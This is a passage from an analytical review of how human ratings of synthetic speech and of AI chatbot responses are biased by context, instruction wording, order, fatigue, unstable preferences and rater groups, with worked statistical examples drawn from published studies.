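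A labelled reference can also bias ratings. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, collected 246,000 ratings of Hindi and Tamil speech from 492 listeners. In the standard test, the best Tamil synthesiser averaged 71.4 and the human recordings 85.2. But when 15 listeners compared the two directly, without knowing which was which, they slightly preferred the synthesiser, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers call this *reference-matching bias*, in which listeners reward a voice for resembling the labelled recording and mark down one whose rhythm is different but equally natural.

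They then removed the labelled copy and kept the hidden one. The Tamil gap shrank from 13.8 points to 2.1, and the gap between the best Hindi synthesiser and the human recordings fell from 16.5 to 7.6. In the Hindi test, the anchor, a filtered human recording, averaged 70.8, above all three synthesisers, probably because it kept the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

Some changes to the list of items barely affect the ratings. When the team added a better synthesiser and a duplicate of an existing one to the Hindi test, the mean scores of the original three synthesisers changed by less than two points. The better synthesiser scored below the human recordings, so it didn't extend the range of scores.

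### The wording and the raters

Listeners' scores also depend on what the experimenter asks. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) gave different groups different instructions for rating the same 200 clips, which came from three speech synthesisers and a human reader.

| What listeners had to judge | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron 2 | VITS | Human |
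|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, with one-word labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| Naturalness, with each label explained | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| Distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| Naturalness, considering fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

VITS ranks first among the synthesisers under two instructions, second under another, and last (by 0.01) under the most detailed one. Each instruction had only nine raters, so some of the variation may come from the raters rather than the wording. But a strict or lenient panel should shift the ratings of all the systems together, and VITS's rating varied by more than a point while FastSpeech2's varied by only 0.15.

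Ratings also varied with the country where workers were recruited. Workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, gave FastSpeech2 a mean of 3.73, while workers in Britain gave it 2.64. The two groups' scores for the human recordings were much closer, at 3.87 and 3.71. Chiang and colleagues suggest possible causes, including differences in regional English, tolerance of unnatural speech and headphones.

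They also screened workers by asking them to pick the more natural clip from each of ten pairs, one human and one synthetic. Only 29 of 90 chose the human clip often enough to qualify. Before screening, FastSpeech2 slightly led Tacotron 2, 3.70 to 3.61. Among those who qualified, Tacotron 2 led 3.51 to 3.17. The workers who qualified may have listened more carefully, but the test also selected for agreement with the researchers about which clips should win. A company that admits only raters who match its own sample labels could narrow its panel in the same way, although the speech result doesn't show how often that happens.

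Readers usually can't check for such effects. Of the 80 speech-synthesis papers that Chiang and colleagues surveyed, 51 didn't report the instructions given to raters and 62 didn't name the platform used to recruit them. *Stuck in the MOS pit* (Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) found that most papers leave out the scale labels, the size of the steps or the instructions, and that many don't make clear whether listeners rated naturalness or overall quality.

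### Why more raters don't help

A context effect adds a term to the rater model from the previous section:

u_ij = ψ_j + c_j + Δ_i + v_i·X.

Here c_j is the shift in item j's rating caused by the test's context. Raters differ in their offsets and random errors, but they share c_j, so the mean approaches ψ_j + c_j as the number of raters grows. Suppose a context lowers a system's rating by 1.28 points and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% interval extends about 0.2 points either side of the lowered mean with 100 independent raters, and about 0.02 with 10,000. Subtracting each rater's offset doesn't remove c_j, because c_j can differ from one item to the next.

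Repeating the test in the same way won't reveal the shift either. Camp, Kenter and colleagues (*MOS vs. AB*, 2023) repeated a large set of Google's speech tests within about a year, using the same clips and questions. The average MOS changed by only 0.015 points. The procedure therefore seems repeatable, but any distortion from the question would have been present both times.

Their study also found that the usual formula understates ordinary sampling error. The two runs of a MOS test differed by 0.068 points on average, 2.83 times what the formula predicted. In tests where listeners compared two clips, the factor was 1.67. The formula treats every rating as independent, but each listener supplies many. Resampling whole listeners instead of single ratings brought the predictions close to the observed differences.

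This problem affects some of the results above. In Cooper and Yamagishi's smallest test, 24 listeners supplied all 384 ratings of each system, so the count of 25 significant pairs may be too high. But even a perfect correction for repeated raters would not remove c_j. To estimate c_j, a researcher has to put the same item into several contexts.

### Small differences in a pair

A preference label involves only two responses, so no wide set of items stretches the scale. Cooper and Yamagishi describe pairwise comparison as an extreme case of narrowing the test, which suggests it should be good at separating similar items. The speech results are consistent with this. Camp and colleagues took 40 cases in which they had both a direct comparison of two systems and a separate MOS test of each. When they repeated the direct comparisons, the new results correlated with the old at 0.975. The differences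 between the separate MOS results correlated at only 0.835.

Something similar may happen with model responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had raters score two responses separately and then choose between them, with no ties allowed. Raters still preferred one response overall in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The researchers take this as evidence that comparison picks up finer differences than a five-point scale.

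Guessing could also produce some of these preferences. The team had three to five raters per pair, kept the three most similar answers and rounded their average. If every rater chose "slightly better" for one side at random, three raters would produce an apparent preference 25% of the time and four raters 62.5% of the time. Five would always produce one, because at least three must choose the same side.

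Magnification also affects training when the label records only the winner, because a reward model then infers the size of a difference from how consistently people choose the same side. Suppose 95% of raters reject a response because of one small typing error. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which is about seven times the gap from a 60–40 split over something much more important. The resulting scores also depend on which responses the developer chooses to compare.

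### Order, earlier items and decoys

Raters might favour whichever response they read first or last. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may leave a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second response also received the higher score more often in the separate helpfulness ratings, by 39.3% to 33.9%, but raters saw both responses when they gave those scores, so order could have affected the scores too.

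Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had a better control because their raters compared the responses in one task and scored each response separately in another. In the comparisons, raters preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37% of the time. But the first responses also received top scores more often when scored separately, 23% against 16%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the first responses were simply better.

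A direct test of order effects would show people the same pair of responses in a randomly assigned order. No published study seems to have done this with human raters of model responses. AI judges are routinely tested in both orders. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, found that they chose the response shown first in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the one shown second in both orders for 4.2%. These figures don't measure how order affects human raters.

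Randomising the order of the responses prevents most of the harm. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, but one vote in ten goes to whichever response comes first. If A always comes first, it gets 64% of the votes. If the order is random, it gets 59%, so the bias makes the preference look slightly weaker instead of favouring one response.

The earlier pairs in a session are harder to control. If they only make a rater stricter, both responses get lower ratings and the winner stays the same. But a rater who has just seen several pairs with huge differences might rate the better response in the next pair "slightly better" instead of "much better", or call the pair a tie. This is an inference from range-frequency theory, since no experiment appears to have kept a pair of model responses fixed and varied the pairs before it.

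Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested the effect of anchors directly, though on ratings of old chatbots, in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. They asked 77 crowdworkers to rate responses for readability and coherence, using any numbers they liked. About half also saw a reference response with a stated value of 100, and this group's ratings were closer to 100 and generally more consistent. The researchers attribute this to anchoring bias, but the reference also gave the group a shared unit of measurement, which would improve consistency even without bias. Either way, close agreement between raters doesn't show that their ratings are accurate.

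A *decoy* is a third option that changes the choice between two others. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the classic experiment, in which people choose between two comparable products. The experimenter then adds a third that is worse than one of them but not clearly worse than the other, and more people choose the product that beats it. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to several options rules this out, because in that model the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on what else is available. The effect is not reliable even in people. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites studies in which it disappeared or reversed when the decoy's qualities changed.

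Both papers report original experiments on language models, and no one appears to have tested decoys on people who label model responses. A rater who compares only two responses sees no third that could act as a decoy, but some developers have asked raters to rank several responses at once and then split each ranking into pairs. If a poor response made a similar but better one look good, the distortion could affect several of the six pairs that come from ranking four responses.

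### Asking for a rating or a choice

The wording of the criterion can also affect a choice between two options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short routes from a driving game, where one route might collect more points while the other reflected better decisions. Changing only the question could move people's choices towards the rule the researchers had in mind, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings. Routes unfold over many steps, and the researchers point out that the distinction between points and decisions largely disappears for single responses. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that some harm labels are products of the way researchers ask for them.

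Asking for a rating instead of a choice changes the result more. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and direct choices for the same responses. In 500 human comparisons, the higher-rated response matched the direct choice only 42% of the time. Raters seemed to give denser responses higher scores but to favour accuracy when comparing two responses.

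The mismatch is less serious than it sounds because "equal" was one of the possible answers, so a pair of responses that both scored 5 counts as inconsistent if the direct choice favors either one. People also disagree within a single format. When Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth rater's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, even with half credit when only the rater or the majority chose "equal".

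The evaluation format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices, then used each to select responses. When people chose directly between responses, the choice-trained model's selections had an 11.2-point advantage over the original language model, compared with 5.3 points for the ratings-trained model's. When people rated the responses instead, the advantages were 4 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the ratings-trained one. A developer who uses the same format for training and evaluation may overestimate the improvement.

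Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the formats more closely by giving both tasks to the same 33 students. Two students judged each of 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. In one task, they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, done at a different time, they either chose the better response and marked how much better it was, or chose neither.

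The students agreed with each other about as much in either format. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.38 when the researchers inferred preferences from ratings and 0.40 when the researchers asked for preferences directly. This doesn't contradict the advantage that Camp and colleagues found for comparisons in speech. Their MOS tests could use different listeners for each system, whereas each student rated both responses in a pair, so a student's strictness didn't affect the preference in either format.

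A student's ratings and direct choice for the same pair matched 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, one format gave a tie and the other a preference, and in the remaining 12% the two formats gave opposite preferences. Students also tended to disagree with each other over different pairs in the two formats. The amount of disagreement over a pair in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with the amount in the other. A developer who drops disputed pairs would therefore drop largely different ones depending on the format.

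Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and choices may measure different things. But no student did the same task twice, so some of the mismatch could be inconsistency that would have appeared even if the format had stayed the same.

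## Fatigue, drift and answers without a settled preference

A person who judges the same item twice may give two different answers. They may be tired the second time, their standards may have moved after hundreds of other items, or they may never have had a firm opinion. Speech researchers have worried most about tiredness, which they manage mainly with short sessions and scheduled breaks. The MUSHRA standard also limits each clip to 12 seconds. Varadhan and colleagues explain that this limit tires listeners less and makes their ratings more stable.

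### Long listening tests

Ratings drift slightly in long tests. Schwarz, Lemaitre and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests*, asked people to rate artificial environmental sounds and found a small but statistically significant rise in scores towards the end. A second test, of wind noise recorded inside cars, gave similar results. The researchers suggest that listeners get used to the flaws in the sounds. If so, breaks may not help much, because rested listeners would get used to the flaws too.

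Schatz, Egger and Masuch (2012), in *The Impact of Test Duration on User Fatigue*, looked for fatigue directly in three laboratory studies. People rated audio, video and web browsing under different network conditions, while the researchers gave them questionnaires and recorded their eye blinks and heart activity. After 90 minutes, participants showed measurable signs of fatigue, but their ratings were still reliable. The researchers recommend 90 minutes as the limit for similar tests, which is at least twice as long as the usual session. Their finding is compatible with the upward drift, since a panel whose scores all rise a little can still rank the items reliably.

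Listeners also sped up during an experiment by Voran, of the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, that let them vote as soon as they had made up their minds. Practice could explain this as easily as carelessness.

The Hindi and Tamil study had a heavier workload than most. Each listener gave 500 ratings, five for each of 100 sentences, with instructions to take a break every 30 minutes. Varadhan and colleagues looked for mental overload using the extended Hindi test described earlier, which had seven clips per sentence. The synthesiser entered twice averaged 68.99 and 68.47, and the team concluded that seven clips caused no significant overload.

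This is only weak evidence about fatigue, because averages over many listeners hide individual lapses. Comparing each listener's first and last pages would be more informative. In a follow-up survey of 89 listeners, 22% found the test difficult or very difficult according to the text, but the published breakdown seems to give 12% and 3% for those two answers.

### Labels that agree less over time

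Labelling projects can last for weeks, much longer than a listening test. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) examines one such project, although its labels record sentiment, not preferences. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500, and the software recorded the time of every label.

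The researchers measured agreement with

κ = (P − 1/5)/(1 − 1/5),

where P is how often two students chose the same one of the five labels. A κ of 0 is what random choices would give, and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, so P fell from about 94% to 68%. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

Two of the students also repeated the same label several times in a row more often in later batches. Their average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "autopilot", but a change in the tweets could have the same effect. If labels came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6 with the proportions of the whole corpus, and about 1.8 in a batch with only 5% positive tweets and the rest split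 evenly between negative and neutral.

Speed doesn't explain the fall in agreement. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. Tweets that caused disagreement took as long to label as the others. Tweet length made little difference either.

The strongest predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

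| Time between first and last label | Tweets | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

A short gap between labels doesn't mean the students were fresh, since three tired people can label a tweet at the same moment. Freshness also can't easily explain why agreement dropped so much when the gap grew from a few seconds to a few minutes, but dropped no further when it reached several hours.

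Coordination seems more likely. To label 901 tweets within a minute of each other, three people would have to start together and keep the same pace, probably in the same room or on a call. They could then discuss difficult tweets or overhear each other's answers. Abdulmumin and colleagues state that the students worked independently and couldn't see each other's labels, but that wouldn't prevent conversation. The researchers also say the line between negative and neutral was often unclear, which makes near-perfect agreement surprising.

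If the students did confer in the early batches, 0.92 overstates how well they agreed independently, and agreement later fell partly because they stopped conferring. Without the 901 tweets labelled near-simultaneously, the average κ is about 0.68. The later batches also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh took a month. Comparing near-simultaneous labels with delayed ones from the same batch would help separate the effect of conferring from these other changes.

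Accuracy is easier to track when each item has a correct answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined people who had sorted small photographs into ten categories. It singled out nine who passed the attention checks but were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first. Because these nine were selected for their decline, the result doesn't show how common such declines are, and a large enough pool would contain a few by chance. The result does suggest that attention checks can miss a drop in accuracy.

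Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, so false alarms were more common later. If the time of day caused the difference, the extra errors all went in the same direction, and averaging more late-morning readings would not remove them.

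### The same pair three days later

Very few preference datasets include repeated questions. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer chatbot responses that draw on stored information about them. Participants supplied requests from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two responses to each, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

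| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

In some mismatches, the rater answered "about the same" the second time rather than reversing the preference. The sample is also small. The 95% interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because the same ten people supplied all the answers. The 15-point gap between weak and strong preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

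A simple model shows what 68% would mean. Suppose a rater has a usual choice for each pair and makes it with probability q, with no ties. Two answers then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q = 0.8. One answer in five would go against the rater's own usual choice. Two people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time, so disagreement between raters doesn't by itself show that they want different things. (Separating the two takes repeated answers from several people.)

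The researchers tested their reward model only on the "much better" pairs, because the weaker preferences were so inconsistent. This left 291 of the 673 pairs in which someone had preferred one response. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices, close to the 74% that raters repeated. A model could still do better than that, because by the same calculation a retest agreement of 74% corresponds to q = 0.85. If it knew everyone's usual choice, it could be right about 85% of the time.

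Other repeat tests, including the video comparisons described earlier, have found better agreement, but on different tasks. Kreiman, a researcher at UCLA, had nine listeners rate the similarity of pairs of music recordings on a seven-point scale. On average, 85.9% of a listener's repeated ratings were within one point of the original, and individual listeners ranged from 66.7% to 100%. Random ratings would fall that close 39% of the time.

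### Answers without an opinion behind them

Even a well-rested rater may change their answer if they had no opinion to begin with. Survey researchers have studied this since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions varied almost randomly from one interview to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this also happens in preference labelling. They distinguish *non-attitudes*, where a person has no preference and responds only because the task requires an answer, from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

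They accept that people often have stable preferences, particularly when one response is clearly better, and that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model could reasonably learn. They worry that training treats this person the same as someone who is guessing or reacting to an irrelevant word in the prompt.

Their experiments reanalyse two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale for how much they liked them. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers used a text-comparison model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

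Both figures probably include some legitimate differences. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, and the PluriHarms total includes four pairs of requests that the researchers thought should get different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. An appendix gives almost the same overall rate, 55%, for about 44,000 pairs that appear to match only on the prompt. If they do match only on the prompt, a rater who scored a good answer at 80 and a bad answer to the same question at 40 would count as inconsistent.

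The stricter analysis of PRISM kept only cases where the prompt, response and model were all identical. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind of response | What happened, in their view | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference to express | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
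| Constructed preference | Different considerations seemed important each time | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the response or the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cared about the issue but had not settled on a view | 1 | A response agreeing with a user's view of people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

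These numbers don't show how common each kind is in PRISM, because the analysis included only inconsistent cases. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They counted all 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to score them differently. But a rater might give a plain greeting a lower score if a warmer one from another model was on the screen, which would be a context effect. A careless rater could produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who pass attention checks are inconsistent too, but people who pass can still lose concentration later.

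PluriHarms made it possible to check whether rewording a request changed its score. It had seven pairs of similar requests, and the researchers judged that three of these pairs asked for the same thing in different words. Of 281 pairs of scores for these requests, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

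The reactor result may partly reflect a real difference. The first version averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, so raters considered the first more harmful. The first mentioned ignoring alarms, while the second mentioned maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. A reasonable person might think the first shows clearer intent to cause damage, although the researchers see only a difference in wording. Either way, a label collected for one version would be a poor guide to the other.

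Repeating questions can also fail to reveal a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently even if the developer meant something else.

### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

Inconsistency would do more damage if it pushed scores in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and raters' inconsistency correlated with their mean harm scores at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be more permissive.

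The limits of the scale could produce much of this pattern. A rater who usually gives harmful requests 95 can go only 5 points higher, so two of their scores are unlikely to be far apart. Suppose two raters each make random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and any score above 100 becomes 100. If one rater's usual score is 50, two of their scores will be at least 15 points apart 29% of the time. If the other's usual score is 95, this happens only about 16% of the time, which makes the stricter rater look almost twice as consistent.

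The seven pairs of requests fit this explanation fairly well.

| Subject of the two requests | Mean harm scores | Raters whose two scores were within 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives* | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% |
| School records | 28.4 and 51.1 | 43% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app* | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% |
| Objects used for self-injury | 63.1 and 68.4 | 67% |
| Cruelty to a cat | 68.2 and 74.2 | 69% |
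| Reactor controls* | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% |
| Gaining children's trust online | 85.9 and 79.5 | 80% |

\* Requests that the researchers considered equivalent.

Raters scored the two versions of a pair most alike when the pair fell near either end of the scale. The school-records and reactor pairs had the fewest close scores, but their two versions also differed most on average. Seven pairs are too few to establish a pattern, especially when some contain real differences between versions, but they show that the same people can look consistent or inconsistent depending on where the requests fall on the scale.

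The bottom of the scale should also make very lenient raters look consistent. The ceiling would therefore produce a negative correlation only if more raters were near the top than near the bottom. That is plausible, since nine of these 14 requests averaged above 50. A fairer test would compare raters with similar average scores, or measure each person's inconsistency relative to how much is possible at their part of the scale.

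The claim matters because filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Removing people at random would also flip some close votes, but probably fewer. If a panel of 100 had vote shares spread evenly from 0 to 100% across requests, removing 50 people at random would flip only about 4% of the majorities.

So the filter probably had a real effect, but it may have worked by removing lenient people instead of unreliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also say the filter raised mean ratings by more than 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves of the panel. Removing one half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. They leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

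### Errors that averaging keeps

Whether these problems survive averaging depends on whether raters share them. The variance of a mean, as given earlier, is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n,

where σ² is the variance of one rater's error and ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors. The formula comes from adding up n errors, whose total has a variance of nσ² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the connections between them, and dividing by n².

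If one rater loses concentration in the morning and another in the afternoon, for unrelated reasons, their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and averaging reduces the effect of the lapses. If ρ = 0.1, the variance of a hundred raters' average error is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times what it would be if their errors were uncorrelated, so the hundred are only as good as 100/10.9, or about nine, independent raters.

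A shift that affects everyone equally, such as a rise in scores as listeners get used to the flaws, stays in the mean however many people take part, as a context effect does. This is worse than correlation, because correlation makes the average less precise, while a common shift makes it wrong by a fixed amount. The same working conditions could cause both. Giving inconsistent raters less weight doesn't correct the shift, because consistent raters share it.

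With preference labels, even independent lapses change the average. If 70% of attentive raters prefer A but one answer in five is a coin flip, A gets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of the votes. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the 66% but doesn't recover the 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.66. The lapses weaken the measured preference for A but don't reverse it.

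### Could strain change what raters prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label under sustained stress, or after reading a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer comforting responses, which acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions, and wait longer before giving advice. Raters often share an employer, a schedule and similar material, so their preferences could shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and don't claim that it happened to any particular model.

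Their calculation uses illustrative rather than measured starting values to show how a small shift in labels could produce a larger shift in the trained model. If 20% of labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The reward gap is then log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. In the ideal solution described earlier, with β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the comforting response by e^1.2, or 3.3. The trained model would choose it 77% of the time if the two responses were otherwise equally likely.

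The hypothesis leads to five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows as they see more distressing content. The other four concern the trained models:

- The comforting style should be strongest in responses about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in factual ones.
- Models trained with different groups of raters, under different working conditions, should differ most on those emotional subjects.
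- When a user is in distress, affected models should spend more of the response on validation and less on redirection.
- On borderline safety requests, such as a message that mentions suicidal thoughts, affected models should be more likely to offer support and less likely to give a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction tests the raters, and checking it requires records that companies keep private. The others would be weak evidence even if they came true, because a company might deliberately train its model to be warm with distressed users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this and several other explanations. They also say that it would count against their account if labels stayed stable over time once researchers allowed for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

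There is very little direct evidence either way. The documented cases of psychological strain come mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people read violent or abusive material all day. Some of the same companies and workers may produce preference labels, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found little public information about conditions in that work. No one has measured ρ among preference raters, so the value of 0.1 is only an example. If ρ were 0.1 within each group, a workforce of 1,000 in groups of 200 would be equivalent to 48 independent raters.

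Researchers in other fields have tested fatigue by experiment. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* assigned 72 people who score spoken answers on an English-language exam to four working patterns, which differed in daily hours and time between breaks. No one seems to have published a similar experiment with people who compare model responses. Researchers could run one on a modest budget by randomly assigning raters to short or long sessions and showing each person some of the same pairs near the beginning and again near the end. Public datasets can't replace this experiment because they rarely include the same person's repeated judgments of a response, and they often don't identify the rater.

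## Groups of raters who want different things

Alert, consistent raters can still disagree because they may want different things from a response, and averaging their scores hides the disagreement. On a scale of 1 to 5, five scores of 3 have a mean of 3, and so do the scores 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, although four of the raters in the second set chose an end of the scale. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 for the first set and 3.2 for the second.

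Real ratings are rarely so divided, but the mean can still be misleading. Seufert (2019), in *Fundamental Advantages of Considering Quality of Experience Distributions over Mean Opinion Scores*, describes a crowdsourcing study in which 68 people scored one item. Thirteen gave it a 1 (bad), 15 a 2, 16 a 3 (fair), 21 a 4 (good) and three a 5. The mean of 2.79 is close to "fair", but only 24% of the raters chose that score, and the most common answer was "good". Another item had a lower mean, 2.39, even though a slightly smaller share of raters called it bad (18% against 19%). Seufert recommends publishing the count for every category, so that readers can calculate the mean, the median or the share of dissatisfied people.

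### How far scores usually spread

The mean limits how much the scores can vary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean can be 5 only if everyone gives a 5, and 1 only if everyone gives a 1, so the variance must be zero at both ends. In between, it is largest when every rater chooses either 1 or 5. For a mean of x, the maximum is −x² + 6x − 5, which is 4 at the middle of the scale and 1.75 at a mean of 4.5. (To see why, note that (u − 1)(5 − u) is never negative for a score u between 1 and 5. Averaging it over the raters shows that the mean of u² is at most 6x − 5, and the variance is the mean of u² minus x².)

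In 2011, Hoßfeld, Schatz and Egger proposed that the variances in a test follow a constant fraction of this maximum:

variance = a(−x² + 6x − 5).

The fraction *a* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the service and the test conditions. *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, 2016) proves that converting existing scores to another scale, say from 0–6 to 1–5, leaves *a* unchanged. However, asking people to use a different scale can change it.

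For the scores 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, a is 3.2/4, or 0.8. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) gives a median a of 0.24 across the 28 sets of results in the 2011 paper. At a mean score of 3, that median gives a variance of 0.96, or a standard deviation of just under one point.

Identical raters can produce a large spread of scores, so the spread alone doesn't show that raters form two camps. Pieper and Voran describe a model in which all raters are identical and each score is random, as if the rater tossed four coins and added one to the number of heads. The item's quality sets the bias of the coins. For a quality of 3 the coins are fair, so 6% of raters give a 1, 25% a 2, 38% a 3, 25% a 4 and 6% a 5. The variance is 1 and a is 0.25, very close to the median in real tests. A panel in which half the people always give a 2 and half always give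 a 4 also has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1.

In 18 real tests, 14 of which were speech tests, the average variance was 0.64, and the coin model predicted more variance than was observed in 17 of them. Camps are therefore not needed to explain the spread of ratings in ordinary listening tests. Some camps could still be present, because two camps of equal size whose typical scores differ by half a point would add only 0.06 to the variance.

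The spread is even less informative when a preference label records only the winner. Hoßfeld and colleagues prove that a always equals 1 on a yes-or-no scale. A 60–40 split therefore has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 whether the raters form two firm camps or all waver.

### Men, women and accents in listening tests

*MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared men's and women's ratings in BVCC, the collection of speech ratings behind the VoiceMOS Challenge. Men gave an average of 2.99 and women 2.89. The gap was about the same for male and female voices, but it shrank steadily as quality rose, from 0.17 points for clips with a MOS between 1 and 2 to 0.03 for clips above 4. Subtracting one constant from all the men's scores would therefore overcorrect the good clips and undercorrect the bad ones.

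The difference of 0.10 points between men's and women's ratings is small compared with the variation between individual ratings, which have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The listener's gender accounts for roughly 0.2% of the variance. The difference is also less certain than the reported p-value of about 5 in 10¹⁷ suggests, because that calculation treats some 39,000 ratings as independent when only about 300 people supplied them. If those people's individual tendencies to rate high or low have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap between 140 men and 160 women has a standard error of nearly 0.06, so a difference of 0.10 could be chance.

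Ren and colleagues then trained a standard MOS predictor on the averaged scores, without giving it any information about gender. Its mean squared error per clip was 0.372 against men's average ratings and 0.430 against women's, even though the typical clip had more female than male listeners. They conclude that the averaged labels encode male standards of perception.

A simpler possibility is that the predictor scored everything a little too high, which would put it closer to whichever group gave higher ratings. By calculation, an excess of a little over a quarter of a point would produce about the same asymmetry. The predictor's correlations with the two groups' ratings, which aren't affected by a constant excess, were almost equal at 0.806 and 0.802. A second model, with separate outputs for men and women, had lower errors for both groups. But its prediction for women was no closer to women's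 ratings than its general prediction, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from knowing the listener's gender.

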